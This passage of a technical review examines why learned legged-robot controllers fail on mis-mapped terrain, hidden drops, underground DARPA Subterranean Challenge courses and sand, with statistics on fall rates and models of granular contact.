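### Foam, acrylic, covered sensors and a mountain

Miki and colleagues set up several tests in which the map would be wrong, and used a decoder to extract the terrain estimate from the controller's belief state. The first obstacle was an opaque foam block, which the sensors registered as solid. The robot prepared to step onto it, but the foam gave way under its foot. The decoded height had matched the map until then, but it dropped as soon as the foot sank and stayed low after the foot lifted off.

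A block of clear acrylic produced the opposite error. The sensors did not register it properly, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until a foot struck the block. The controller then raised its height estimate and changed the gait to match.

With its sensors covered, the robot also climbed two stairs and came back down. It hit the first riser on the way up, adjusted, and continued. On the way down, its front feet landed hard, but its hind feet landed softly because the front feet had already found the lower level. No number of attempts was reported for these demonstrations, so they show that the fallback can work but not how often it does.

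The longest trial was a 2.2 km loop over the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 m of climbing. The route had a wet, rocky ascent, high steps, tangled tree roots and a very slippery descent through forest. Overhanging plants at times badly distorted the map. ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with 35 on the official hiking sign, and finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking guide. It stopped only for the detached shoe and a battery change. Finishing without a fall is impressive, but a single run is weak evidence about rare failures, because a robot that fell once every 730 m on average would still complete 2.2 km without falling about one time in twenty.

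None of the map errors described above caused a fall in these deployments or on the competition courses where the same controller was used, so for this controller they remained only potential triggers. However, a hiking trail is mostly continuous ground.

### Why a hidden drop is different

Miki and colleagues predicted that the policy could fail in front of a narrow cliff or a stepping stone. The edge hides what lies beyond it, so the map lacks information about that area. The policy then acts as if the surface continued, and the robot may step off and fall.

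From a distance, a sensor can see only a little way below an edge. If the sensor is at height H and horizontal distance d from the edge, its line of sight past the edge drops by H/d for every metre. Across a gap of width w, it can see the far wall only to a depth of wH/d. A sensor 0.6 m high and 1.2 m from a gap 0.3 m wide sees the top 15 cm of the far wall, so it gets the same readings from a ditch 20 cm deep as from a shaft 3 m deep. As the robot approaches, the line of sight steepens and the sensor sees deeper, provided that it can look down far enough and the robot's legs don't block its view.

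Where the map is missing a height, the deployed software fills in a random one. The policy learned in training to ignore such noise and rely on its memory and body readings, which are consistent with solid ground until the robot reaches the edge.

Falling back on body readings works for a raised obstacle because the collision reveals the obstacle while other feet still support the body. At a drop, the robot does no better than the blind controller at a cliff edge, because it detects the missing contact too late. The unsupported front of the body falls roughly 5 cm in the first 0.1 seconds and 20 cm in the first 0.2 seconds. The robot lands hard if there is ground within reach of the leg, as on the covered-sensor stairs; otherwise, the foot never makes a contact that the policy could react to.

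Simulated trials in *PointWalker* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) show a similar divide. A blind policy crossed 82.6% of the hardest stairs and 84.1% of the hardest slopes, but only 18.5% of gaps, 11.7% of narrow beams and 6.4% of stepping-stone courses. Lack of sight does not explain all of these failures. The hardest gaps were 1.1 m wide and required a running jump, and the blind policy also did badly on platforms up to 1.2 m high, where the robot can detect the obstacle by touch but cannot tell from touch how to climb it.

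### Navigation that reacts to a missed step

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on a real ANYmal in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*. They kept the walking policy by Miki and colleagues and let the robot step into a pit that was missing from its map. The policy could not recover by itself. The test showed that a hidden drop, previously only a potential triggering condition for this controller, was an actual one.

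The remedy was a second policy that sent velocity commands to the walking policy. It based these commands on a 3 m square map of passable ground, height samples around the feet, and body readings that included joint torques and recent accelerations. During training, half of the obstacles and pits were hidden from the second policy. When a foot sank well below the mapped ground, it commanded the robot to move away from the pit, then resumed the route once the robot was stable. On the real robot, sideways commands dragged the trapped leg out.

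In simulation, Jin and colleagues compared this policy with a conventional planner and with an otherwise identical policy trained with every hazard visible. The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their target within 18 seconds.

| Hazard and share visible | Trained with half the hazards hidden | Trained with every hazard visible | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pits, 100% | 98.0 | 99.7 | 100 |
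| Pits, 50% | 92.7 | 74.0 | 77 |
| Pits, 0% | 93.0 | 57.3 | 57 |
| Obstacles, 100% | 93.7 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Obstacles, 50% | 92.0 | 54.0 | 61 |
| Obstacles, 0% | 84.0 | 33.3 | 53 |

Training with hidden hazards barely reduced performance when the map was right and improved it greatly when the map was wrong. When Jin and colleagues removed the height samples, performance fell on pits but changed little among obstacles, which further supports the distinction between obstacles and drops. They suggest that the other readings are enough to detect a collision but too slow to reveal a missed step, whereas the height samples let the controller detect a pit when a foot is far below the mapped ground.

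The policy still reacts to a pit only after a foot has gone in, so it can save the robot there but not at a cliff. It also could not handle kinds of map noise absent from training. Because it always avoids ground the map marks as impassable, a false obstacle can block it permanently.

### Maps that keep unseen ground uncertain

*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) points out that training with heavy map noise produces a robust but conservative policy that struggles where feet have to land precisely. Stepping stones instead require a policy that relies closely on the map.

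In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in two stages. It first learned to place its feet using a perfect map, then continued on harder terrain with noise and drift. A policy trained with noise and drift from the start did well enough on stairs and rough ground but worse on stepping stones and beams. A real ANYmal running the two-stage policy crossed stepping stones and a beam 19 cm wide. The policy could therefore handle one of the two situations in which Miki and colleagues had expected falls, at least where the map showed the stones.

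For ground that the map does not show, Zhang and colleagues gave every cell an uncertainty as well as a height. A small network estimates both from each depth image, and the policy reads both. The difficult part is combining successive images. Standard methods treat each one as new evidence, so after ten similar guesses about a hidden spot the stated variance falls to a tenth, although no camera has seen the spot. Zhang and colleagues instead limit how much confidence a single image can add:

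σ̂² = max(σ_t², 0.5 σ_prior²),

where σ_t² is the variance of the new estimate and σ_prior² the variance already in the map. The new height then replaces the old one with probability

p = σ̂⁻² / (σ̂⁻² + σ_prior⁻²),

so the more certain estimate usually wins. Repeating an uncertain guess never makes it certain, and a clear view of the same spot can still replace it quickly.

In simulated tests on unfamiliar terrain, policies that received the map's uncertainty did better than those without it. Deleting depth points did not lower the success rate and sometimes raised it slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger number of uncertain cells made the robot more careful, which is close to the behavior Miki and colleagues had hoped for.

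A comparison in the same study reproduced the predicted failure almost exactly. An alternative mapping network, which filled in unseen terrain based on its training data, mapped a continuous floor under the robot's feet where there was none. The robot misstepped and could not recover.

A planner can also use uncertainty to choose a route before the robot reaches difficult ground. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes one that penalizes routes over uncertain ground. Its predictions of where the robot would remain stable had a 37% lower average error than those of planners that considered only obstacles or only roughness.

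These gains apply to a narrower range of conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not design their controller for high grass or snow, where the older controller walked without falling, and they propose combining the two types of controller.

### Policies without a map

A controller can also avoid map errors caused by slipping if it doesn't build a map. The PointWalker policy by Li and colleagues, which runs on the X30, a 55 kg quadruped from the Chinese company Deep Robotics, uses raw lidar points instead. Four lidars at the corners of the body cover the ground ahead and underneath. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 350 points from the last tenth of a second. An attention mechanism weights each point by its relevance to the robot's current motion and picks out the few that matter for the next step. Because the policy doesn't need to align these points with older measurements, a slipping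 foot cannot cause alignment errors.

On the hardest simulated terrain, this policy succeeded in 90.1% of trials on average, against 87.4% for a version that converted the same recent points into a height map and 84.8% for one using forward depth images. On gaps, the success rates were 86.1%, 82.4% and 71.5%. The height-map version's lower score reflects the detail lost by storing one height per cell. Because it used only recent points, the comparison does not measure how much drift would have lowered the score further.

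On real terrain, the robot crossed stairs, a platform and a 20° slope with two of its four lidars covered. It also walked a 2.5 km mountain route with 200 m of climbing in about 46 minutes, carrying 25 kg. A drawback of having no map is that the policy can respond only to what the lidars currently detect.

Raw lidar points can also mislead a policy. Li and colleagues trained one version of their policy only on solid stairs, and it stalled at the foot of a real steel-grating staircase, where some of the lidar beams passed through the grating. The full version, which had trained with simulated gratings, climbed the same staircase.

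*UniPoint* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a two-legged robot, combining lidar with two depth cameras. The robot still managed stairs and a 40 cm platform with the lidar completely covered. A comparison policy that used an elevation map failed completely on thin upright barriers.

Raw measurements don't reveal whether a surface is soft, either. *Omni-Perception* (2025) describes a quadruped whose lidar-based policy treated grass on one side of a narrow passage as a dangerous obstacle. The robot swerved into the grass on the other side, where everything around it registered as dangerous, and the mission failed. The lidar's position also matters. In *REASAN* (2025), a quadruped with a lidar above its head avoided obstacles 34 cm tall but not 30 cm ones, which the sensor could not detect.

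### Drop-offs in recent tests

Drops still cause recorded failures, though mostly in particular situations, such as when the ground is too close for the sensors to see. *QuadPiPS* (2025), which uses a model-based controller on a quadruped, notes that a camera pointing straight ahead misses much of the terrain just in front of the robot as it steps down from a platform. The robot stumbled after one such step, but the controller recovered. *StairMaster* (2026) identifies a related problem for the hind legs on stairs with open gaps between narrow treads, because each tread leaves the camera's view as it passes under the body.

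A robot can also fail by missing the far side of a gap. Li and colleagues trained one version of PointWalker without any allowance for speeding up before a gap. It hit the far edge of a 0.8 m gap with its nose and was left hanging. The full version crossed the gap, but in simulation it still failed about one in seven attempts at the widest gaps.

Researchers now also build hidden drops into training. *LEAP* (2026) describes a navigation policy that controls a movable camera as well as the robot's path. In one of its simulated landscapes, two bridges join two platforms, and one bridge has a pit that the robot can't see until it is close. The policy therefore has to learn where to look before committing to a route. The random map errors of 2022 did not link hidden ground to danger in this way.

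Most of these tests count a crossing as success and provide ground on the other side. At a cliff, the robot should refuse a forward command, and a success rate for crossings does not measure that. He et al. found a hint of such a refusal in simulation. When they commanded a robot on a narrow beam to turn, their policy's attention stayed on the beam instead of moving to the ground beside it.

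## Tunnels, rails and smoke: ANYmal robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

Between 2019 and 2021, teams in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge sent robots into unfamiliar underground courses, with an hour to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins. Nobody could touch the robots during a run, whereas in the forest trials an operator stood by to put the robot back into a stable posture after a failure. One supervisor outside could send commands by radio, but a robot that got stuck beyond radio range had to free itself or stay there. The contest is therefore a good source of evidence on stalls and shutdowns as well as falls. CERBERUS, the team that won the final, used ANYmal robots throughout and changed their walking controller twice.

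### From a mine to a power station

The first round, the Tunnel Circuit, was held in August 2019 in a research mine in Pittsburgh. Team CERBERUS entered two ANYmals with a model-based controller that chose footholds from an elevation map. In *CERBERUS*, Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues (2022) report that slipping feet and bad depth-camera data, for example over puddles, corrupted the map. The controller then made the wrong movements, and the robots could not go on. The controller had a reflex to steady the robot after a serious slip, but it could not repair a map that the slip had shifted. The team also tried flat feet and powered wheels, but the wheels slipped in the mud. The two ANYmals scored one point in total over four runs.

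The Urban Circuit took place in February 2020 in an unfinished nuclear power station in Washington State. For this event, the team replaced the depth camera with a lidar that coped better with reflections, and the model-based controller with the blind learned one by Lee and colleagues. Mapping errors could still affect route planning, but no longer foot placement. The robots' speed rose from 0.2 m/s to 0.45 m/s, and one walked down a staircase with 18 cm risers and a slope of about 45°.

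Lee and colleagues report a failure rate of zero for the controller over the four 60-minute missions. However, Tranzatto and colleagues describe three times in the same missions when one of the two robots stopped making progress. In one run, an ANYmal descended a first flight of stairs under remote control but could go no further, while the other stopped at a dead end because of a bug in its mission software. In another run, a robot got permanently stuck on an obstacle outside radio range. The two accounts are consistent only if "failure" means something like a fall. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute the loss of the stuck robot to the mission software, which did not respond properly to its being stuck. The blind policy did not free the robot either, so the walking controller and the missing recovery routine both contributed to the loss.

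Route planning caused further delays. The exploration software did not account for whether the robots could walk over the ground ahead, so it sometimes sent them towards places they could not pass. If a separate check detected impassable ground within 30 cm, it stopped the robot, backed it up and requested a new route.

### Learned motion costs

The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, with two 30-minute preliminary runs and a 60-minute prize round. The course combined tunnels, a mock subway station and caves. By then the ANYmals were a newer model and ran the perceptive controller by Miki and colleagues, which follows velocity commands.

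Several programs produced those commands. An exploration planner chose where to go next, using a map of 20 cm cubes that could miss an object as large as a traffic cone. A navigation planner refined the route on an elevation map with 4 cm cells, and a path follower turned the route into velocities. Another program made the robot retrace its path if it had not moved for a set time.

Wellhausen and Hutter (2023), in *ArtPlanner*, describe the navigation planner. It samples possible positions for the robot and keeps those in which the body touches nothing and each leg can reach ground that is safe to step on. A neural network then estimates what it would cost to walk from each position to its neighbours. To train this network, the developers placed a simulated robot at random spots on random terrain and commanded it to walk straight towards a nearby goal while outside forces disturbed it. Repeating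 each attempt gave the average time and energy of the successful walks and the share of attempts that failed. The cost of a step in the route is

c = w_t c_t + w_e c_e + w_r c_r,

where c_t and c_e are time and energy as fractions of the largest values in the training data, and c_r is the probability of failure. For the final, the weights were 1 for time, 0 for energy and 5 for risk. A 20% chance of failure therefore cost as much as the slowest walk in the training data. The planner discarded steps above a risk limit and searched the remainder for the cheapest route.

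The effect was clearest at a railway track whose high rails were close to the limit of what the robots could cross. The exploration planner's route went straight over the rails, but the navigation planner led the robots around or between them. Where a robot had to step onto the track, it turned first, then walked straight along the track with a rail between its left and right legs. In the cave section, the navigation planner also avoided a slope that was gentle enough on average but too rough and rocky to climb.

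Wellhausen and Hutter later compared the routes from the prize round. The average estimated risk was 0.03 for the navigation planner and 0.12 for the exploration planner. This comparison favours the navigation planner, which had chosen its routes using the same network that estimated the risk. The collision figures depend less on that network. More than a third of the positions collided with something on the elevation map in 2.44% of the exploration planner's routes and 0.05% of the navigation planner's.

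### The rail and the platform edge

On the first preliminary day, with the navigation planner already in use, an ANYmal in the tunnel section got a foot stuck in a railway track. The joints pull towards their targets like springs, so the motors of a trapped leg keep drawing current. The robot kept trying to walk forwards until this demand for current forced it to shut down.

The policy was at fault for continuing to push forward, and the software above it was at fault for not cancelling the forward command in time. The motion costs may also have been too low for the actual danger. They were based on failures on simulated height maps, which cannot represent overhangs. The foot may have slid under the head of the rail, and no simulated robot had been caught that way.

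Two days later, the prize round went more smoothly. In *Winner of the World’s Hardest Robotics Challenge Builds on ANYmal*, an interview on the website of the manufacturer, ANYbotics, Marco Hutter of ETH Zurich says no robot fell or had hardware trouble in the final run. His account is consistent with the team's own record, but it covers only the prize round and leaves out the shutdown on the rails.

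A robot also nearly fell during the first preliminary run. It had reached the subway station, where the platform ended in a sharp drop with a wall a few metres beyond, and the exploration planner proposed a route through the empty space above the tracks. Common ways of filling gaps in a map would have joined the platform to the wall with flat ground or a gentle slope, so the motion costs were not a reliable warning of the drop.

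The navigation planner used a simpler rule to keep the robot away from the edge. It filled in small gaps in the areas marked as safe for stepping, then shrank those areas by a fixed margin. Filling the gaps first meant that the margin did not rule out obstacles the robot could easily step over. The planned route ended at a safe distance from the edge. Without the margin, the robot would have stepped onto the edge and possibly over it, and Wellhausen and Hutter conclude that the margin most likely prevented a severe fall. The policy can't be credited with this, since its developers had predicted that it could walk off a hidden drop. The absence of falls in the final is therefore due to the policy and the planner together.

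### Stalls on stairs, poles and moving obstacles

Staircases stopped robots that could have walked on them. In the first preliminary run, one ANYmal stopped at the top of a long descending flight because the lower part was outside the field of view of the lidar on its back. This left the exploration planner with no mapped ground to plan on, so the supervisor sent a waypoint that took the robot directly down the stairs.

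The robots also would not climb stairs, either in that run or in the prize round, because the team's cost network was tuned in a way that rated stairs as too risky. A newer version of the network handled stairs well, but the team expected few stairs on the course and chose the version it had tested for longer.

Map errors delayed the robots in two ways but did not make them lose their balance. Once, in the prize round, an error in the position estimate made the elevation map drift upwards until the mapped ground reached the robot's knees. The navigation planner rejected the starting position because it was inside the ground, and produced no route. The mission software detected the problem, erased the map and planned again. In the cave section, low ceilings appeared on the map as walls across the path. Each false wall moved back as the robot approached it, so the robots could advance only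 a little at a time.

The collision with a scaffolding pole had several causes. The navigation planner first routed the robot to the right of the pole, then switched to a slightly shorter route on the left just as the robot began to move. The path follower started on new routes up to half a second late. At 0.7 m/s, the speed the team had set for the final, a robot covers 35 cm in that time. The robot had therefore already moved to the right, and came so close to the pole that its sensors could no longer detect it.

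The next route went right again, and the robot got stuck. Because the pole was missing from the map, all later routes led straight through it. After about 20 seconds the robot happened to drift left and came free. Planning, timing and mapping were at fault, while the walking policy kept the robot upright as it pushed against the pole.

DARPA had also built traps that closed a passage after a robot entered. One of these blocked ANYmal 1 in the tunnel section. After a stall, the robot's software made it retrace its path, which could work only if that path was still open, but the obstacle lay across it too. Only the supervisor could cancel the manoeuvre, and the robot was out of radio range, so it stayed there for the rest of the round. ANYmal 4 got stuck in the same way in the urban section, but it was within radio range, and the supervisor sent it elsewhere.

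Smoke did less harm. The robots set off smoke machines as they walked, and the smoke gave the cameras false details to track and could also mislead the lidar. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reports that position tracking on the robots remained reliable because it combined several sensors. When the estimate from the cameras failed its checks, the system first fell back on the estimate from the legs. Slipping feet corrupt that estimate, so smoke over slippery ground could be worse than either alone, though the team reports no such case.

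### How much zero falls can show

The four ANYmals walked 1,738 m in the prize round but spent about half of their time on the course standing still or out of action. The last column of the table shows each robot's time on the course multiplied by the share of that time it was operational.

| Robot | Distance (m) | Time on course (min) | Operational share | Operational time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
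| ANYmal 1 | 240 | 57 | 31.1% | 17.7 |
| ANYmal 2 | 687 | 60 | 69.0% | 41.4 |
| ANYmal 3 | 311 | 47 | 34.1% | 16.0 |
| ANYmal 4 | 500 | 50 | 57.5% | 28.8 |
| Total | 1,738 | 214 | 48.6% | 103.9 |

If falls occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none over an exposure T is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still give a fall-free result at least 5% of the time satisfies

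e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3.0 / T.

The upper bound is about 1.7 falls per kilometre (T = 1.738 km) and also about 1.7 falls per operational hour (T = 1.73 hours), because the robots averaged almost exactly 1 km per hour. At that rate, a robot walking the average distance of 435 m would fall in about 53% of missions. The true rate may be far lower, but the prize round alone isn't enough to show that.

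The formula treats every metre as equally risky, but Wellhausen and Hutter describe most of the course as flat and easy for this controller. If only a tenth of the distance had been difficult, the bound for difficult ground would be about 17 falls per kilometre. The formula also assumes that falls are independent, which is doubtful because all four robots ran the same policy on the same course, so one awkward spot could have brought down several of them. The bound applies only to the policy used with the navigation planner, which steered the robots away from some of the worst ground.

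More walking lowers the upper bound on the fall rate only if the conditions are comparable. Adding the 2.2 km hike on the Etzel, which also had no falls, would lower the bound to about 0.8 falls per kilometre, assuming a mountain path and an underground course are equally likely to cause a fall. For the blind controller in the Urban Circuit, the bound would be 0.37 falls per hour if both robots had walked for all four hours, but they walked for less, so it is higher. A robot would have to walk about 300 km without falling to support a claim of at most one fall per 100 km.

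The pole and the two moving obstacles each left a robot physically stuck. That is three cases in 1.738 km, or 1.7 per kilometre, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 5. The organisers had set two of the three traps deliberately, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary tunnels. A robot can be frequently immobile even if it stays upright. ANYmal 1 never fell, but it was operational for only 18 of its 57 minutes.

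### Spot in the same final

Legged robots became standard during the contest. In 2019, only two of the eleven teams relied mainly on them, and both did poorly. In the final, the six highest-scoring teams all used quadrupeds. CERBERUS used ANYmals, and the other five used Boston Dynamics' Spot, which then had a model-based walking controller. Spot needed a special mode for stairs and had to face them in the right direction, whereas ANYmal, with its learned controller, could climb them at any angle without switching modes.

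This advantage did not decide the contest. CSIRO Data61, an Australian team with Spots, tracked robots and drones, found 23 objects, the same number as CERBERUS, and lost only because it reported its last one later. The next Spot teams scored 18, 17, 13 and 7. These scores are poor evidence on whether learned or model-based controllers fall less often, because they also depend on mapping, radio links and the supervisor's decisions, and a team could lose a robot to a fall and still score well.

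### A blind robot with an escape routine

The robot lost in the Urban Circuit showed that a blind controller needs some way to respond when it gets stuck. *Rough Terrain Navigation for a Quadruped Robot* (Irie, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a Unitree Go2 with such a response. A Japanese team entered it in the Quadruped Robot Challenge in Yokohama in May 2024, on a 30 m course of tilted blocks, soft foam, diagonal rails, crates with holes, and pallets with rotating pipes. The robot used lidar to follow a route and avoid walls, but its walking policies used only readings from its own body. It had one policy for slow walking, one for fast walking, and one for standing up after a fall. The slow-walking policy was trained on simulated slopes with obstacles modelled on the course.

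The software estimated the robot's speed from the movement of its legs. If the estimate stayed near zero for two seconds, it treated the robot as stuck. It then chose the forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn at random, setting each to its maximum, its minimum or zero. It held this command for 0.3 seconds, checked for movement, and tried another if the robot was still stuck. Irie and colleagues used extreme values because a moderate command often produces too little force to free a leg. They made the selection random because the robot could not see its feet and human operators also needed trial and error to free it.

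Sliding feet can cause errors in this speed estimate, as they do in an elevation map, so the software may not detect that the robot is stuck. If the robot's belly is caught on an obstacle and its feet are scraping over a slippery surface, it could stay there without triggering the escape routine.

In the final round, the robot crossed all five sections on its own, then turned back and completed two more. Repeated escapes had used up time, and the five-minute limit expired while it was on the pallets. It scored 56 of 80 points for mobility, and the team had the highest total of the six entrants over the semi-final and final. The rules multiplied points for autonomous walking by four, so the margin of victory overstates how much better the robot walked.

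In one failure, the Go2 got stuck on an obstacle and kept trying to escape until its built-in motor controller stopped responding. Irie and colleagues had seen this happen when a joint stayed under load for a long time without being able to move. The failure resembles ANYmal's shutdown on the railway track, although the two robots come from different manufacturers and ran different policies. In both cases, an obstacle held the leg, the software kept commanding movement, and the electronics stopped working before the leg came free. An escape routine that uses maximum speeds can free a leg sooner, but it also adds to the load.

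Terrain can cause a fall and also prevent the robot from getting up. Hutter counts the ability to get up again among the advantages of legged robots, and the Go2 did this reliably on flat ground. But on the foam, its legs sometimes sank too deep to raise the body, and in the semi-final the team had to reset it by hand. On a slope with obstacles, its feet could not reach the ground well enough to push off. One fall also left the lidar facing the ground and nearby obstacles, and the robot lost track of its position.

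Irie and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a setting where a fall or misstep does no serious damage. On a narrow bridge, a random sideways command at full speed could make a stalled robot fall.

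## Sand, gravel and collapsing ground: the KAIST controller and its successors

Dry sand can support a standing robot but flow when a foot pushes harder. Lee and colleagues had shown that a blind policy trained on rigid ground could cross mud and moss, but only at walking pace. In 2023, Choi, Ji and colleagues at KAIST added yielding ground to the simulator in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion on Deformable Terrain*, and their quadruped, Raibo, ran on a beach at 3.03 m/s. Several groups have since refined the KAIST ground model, mostly for two-legged robots. Errors in the model matter more under their long soles than under a quadruped's small feet.

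### How sand pushes back on a foot

A foot that presses slowly into sand meets resistance from friction between the grains. Liao and Qian (2026), in *Failure Mechanisms and Risk Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion on Granular Slopes*, write this force as

F = kAz,

where A is the area of the foot, z its depth and k the strength of the sand. The foot sinks until F equals the load on it.

The strength k depends heavily on how well the grains lock together. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, calculate it as

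k = ρg(894μ³ − 386μ² + 89μ),

where ρ is the density of the sand and μ the tangent of its angle of internal friction. Suppose a 25 kg robot trots on two feet at a time, each a flat disc 6 cm across, over sand with a density of 1,500 kg/m³. Each foot then carries about 123 N.

| | Loose sand | Firm sand |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of internal friction | 20° | 35° |
| Strength k (N/cm³) | 0.36 | 2.65 |
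| Force on the foot at 2 cm depth (N) | 20 | 150 |
| Depth at which the sand carries 123 N (cm) | 12 | 1.6 |

On the firm sand, the foot sinks no more than the depth of a small dip, but on the loose sand it sinks 12 cm unless the shin helps carry the load.

A fast foot meets further resistance because it has to set grains in motion. The grains under it pack into a solid cone that travels with it, and this added mass makes the foot behave as if it were heavier. Aguilar and Goldman (2015), in *Robophysical study of jumping dynamics on granular media*, worked out the effect for a jumping robot with a round foot, and Choi and colleagues adapted it to a quadruped. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, use an extended version. With depth, speed v and acceleration a all counted as positive downwards, the force is

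F = F_g(z) + c_d (dm_a/dz) v² + m_a a.

The first term, F_g, is the resistance to slow movement, which grows with depth. The second is drag, which grows with the square of the speed. Here m_a is the added mass, dm_a/dz is the rate at which it increases with depth, and c_d is an adjustable factor. The third term is the force needed to accelerate grains that are already moving with the foot.

If the foot in the example moves all the sand directly in its path and c_d is 1, the drag is 4 N at 1 m/s and 38 N at 3 m/s. The drag at 3 m/s is nearly twice the loose sand's resistance to a slow-moving foot at a depth of 2 cm. A model based on depth alone can therefore be badly wrong for a running robot.

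### The beach and the air mattress

Earlier legged robots lost much of their speed on loose ground. Li, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2009) reported in *Sensitive dependence of the motion of a legged robot on granular media* that SandBot, a 2.3 kg robot with six rotating legs, reached only about half its hard-ground top speed. In an earlier, simpler attempt to train on yielding ground, *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Lee taught a simulated quadruped to walk on tiles that sank by up to 5 cm. They found that the policy needed the recent positions and speeds of its feet as input.

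Choi and colleagues varied the parameters of their contact model during training, so the simulated ground ranged from soft beach sand to asphalt. Their blind controller used a recurrent network to infer the properties of the ground from the body readings, and the policy adjusted the gait to match.

Raibo ran at 3.03 m/s on the beach, even with its feet completely buried whenever they carried weight. The same controller also ran on vinyl flooring, grass and an athletics track. On an air mattress, the robot turned at 1.54 radians per second (about 88° per second) without losing its balance. A mattress contains no grains and springs back after each step, so the policy had learned to handle ground unlike the sand in its simulator.

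Choi and colleagues also compared their controller with one trained as if the ground were rigid, and concluded that training must include suitable contact experience. They argued that learned policies perform poorly outside the conditions they were trained in, especially at high speed.

Their contact model spread the force evenly over the foot and calculated sideways forces from ordinary friction and a spring-like resistance, rather than from the physics of sand. Both simplifications are reasonable for a small foot that lands nearly flat, but a long sole can sink further at one end than at the other.

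### Summing forces over a sole

Resistive force theory handles such feet by dividing the surface into small patches. It calculates the force on each patch as if the others were not there, then adds the forces up:

F = ∫ α(β, γ) |z| dS,

where dS is the area of a patch, |z| its depth, β its tilt, γ its direction of motion, and α the resistance per unit of area and depth. Li, Zhang and Goldman (2013), in *A Terradynamics of Legged Locomotion on Granular Media*, measured α by moving a thin plate through grains at 1 cm/s at different angles. A single scaling factor then adapts the results to a particular sand.

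How strongly sand resists a foot depends heavily on the direction of the push. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (Vyas, 2026) lists the theory's standard coefficients, which before scaling give a resistance of 1.00 N/cm³ for a flat plate pushed straight down but only 0.37 N/cm³ for an upright plate pushed sideways. Sand that supports a robot's weight well may therefore resist its feet much less when they push sideways.

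The original theory covers slow movement in a vertical plane. Kamohara and colleagues used a three-dimensional version that also gives the sideways forces when a robot turns or tilts but leaves out added mass. Luo and colleagues divided the soles into 154 elements about 2 cm across and gave each its own cone of moving grains. Their model includes added mass but calculates horizontal forces from friction and a separate drag formula.

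Kamohara and colleagues trained policies with both approaches and tested them in a much more detailed simulation of sand. All the policies walked in circles on flat and rough ground. On sand 30 cm deep with an internal friction angle of only 20°, the policy trained with three-dimensional resistive force theory succeeded in 85% of runs, compared with 8% for one trained with the multi-cone model from *MILD* and 3% for one trained with the two-dimensional theory plus ordinary friction. The single-contact model by Choi and colleagues made a two-legged robot slide too much for training to work.

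The test favoured the policy trained with the three-dimensional theory, because that theory's coefficients come from the same kind of simulation used for the test. The result is still good evidence that horizontal forces matter in deep sand, since the policies trained with simplified versions of those forces were the ones that failed.

### Sinking feet that catch on the next swing

A swing that clears a hard floor by a few centimetres can drag a sunken foot through soft sand and trip the robot.

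Kamohara and colleagues trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a 35 kg two-legged robot, to adjust its steps to the strength of the ground. The teacher policy received the strength of the simulated sand as an input, and the student policy estimated it from recent body readings. In simulation, the robot lifted its feet about 9 cm on stiff ground and up to 16 cm on softer ground. On a real pile of loose sand, at 0.5 m/s, its feet cleared the surface as it stepped. With a comparison policy that lacked the estimator, the robot repeatedly dragged a foot into the sand and lost its balance.

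They also compared policies trained on simulated sand with one trained on rigid ground. In the simulated tests, the robot had to cross the ground at commanded speeds of 1.0 to 2.5 m/s.

| Ground | Policy trained on rigid ground | Policies trained on simulated sand |
|---|---|---|
| Basalt, simulated | 98% success | 100% success |
| Sand, simulated | 0% success | 100% success |
| Poppy seeds, simulated | 0% success | 100% success |
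| Dry sand, real | Walked well up to 1.0 m/s, failed above 1.5 m/s | Worked at all speeds up to 2.5 m/s |
| Basalt, real | Failed at all speeds from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s | Worked at all speeds up to 2.5 m/s |

Dry sand was thus a triggering condition for the rigid-ground policy only when the robot moved fast, so an operational design domain that allows "sand" would also have to specify a speed.

The simulation underestimated how hard basalt is to cross. The rigid-ground policy almost always crossed simulated basalt, the stiffest of the three materials, but it could not stay upright on real basalt. Kamohara and colleagues attribute this failure to the combination of slipping grains and uneven ground, so a material's stiffness alone does not predict how dangerous it is.

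Luo and colleagues saw a similar problem on polyurethane foam with the SA01, a two-legged robot from EngineAI. Under policies trained with simpler contact models, including rigid ground, the robot did not lift its feet high enough and either reached its joint limits or lost its balance. Under the policy trained with the multi-element model, it completed ten cycles of walking forwards and backwards at 1.2 m/s on each of seven surfaces, including foam, grass and sand, without a failure. Blind robots also lift their feet too little on high steps, but here the obstacle forms when the foot sinks into the surface.

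### Lost push-off

A robot can also stay upright but make no progress because the ground absorbs its push. The foot is much lighter than the body, so when the leg extends, the foot can drive deep into the sand before the body starts to move. *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research* describes a controller by Roberts and Koditschek that adds damping to the leg in proportion to how fast the foot is sinking. This greatly reduces the energy lost to the sand. *Virtual Energy Management for Physical Energy Savings in a Legged Robot* explains that a larger foot also helps, because the supporting force grows with the foot's area.

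On a slope, most of the lost speed comes from sideways slip. Liao and Qian ran a 350 g six-legged robot, programmed with a fixed gait, up a tilting bed of glass beads. Its speed fell from 15.7 cm/s on the level to 11.0 cm/s at 10° and 5.0 cm/s at 20°. At 20°, the beads' resistance to a sideways push was only about 40% of its value on the level. Their resistance to downward pressure hardly changed with the slope, which counted against the researchers' first suspicion that the feet were sinking deeper.

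A leg can push the robot uphill only after it has gone deep enough for the sand behind it to hold. The sideways resistance grows with the square of the depth,

F_s = k_s W d²,

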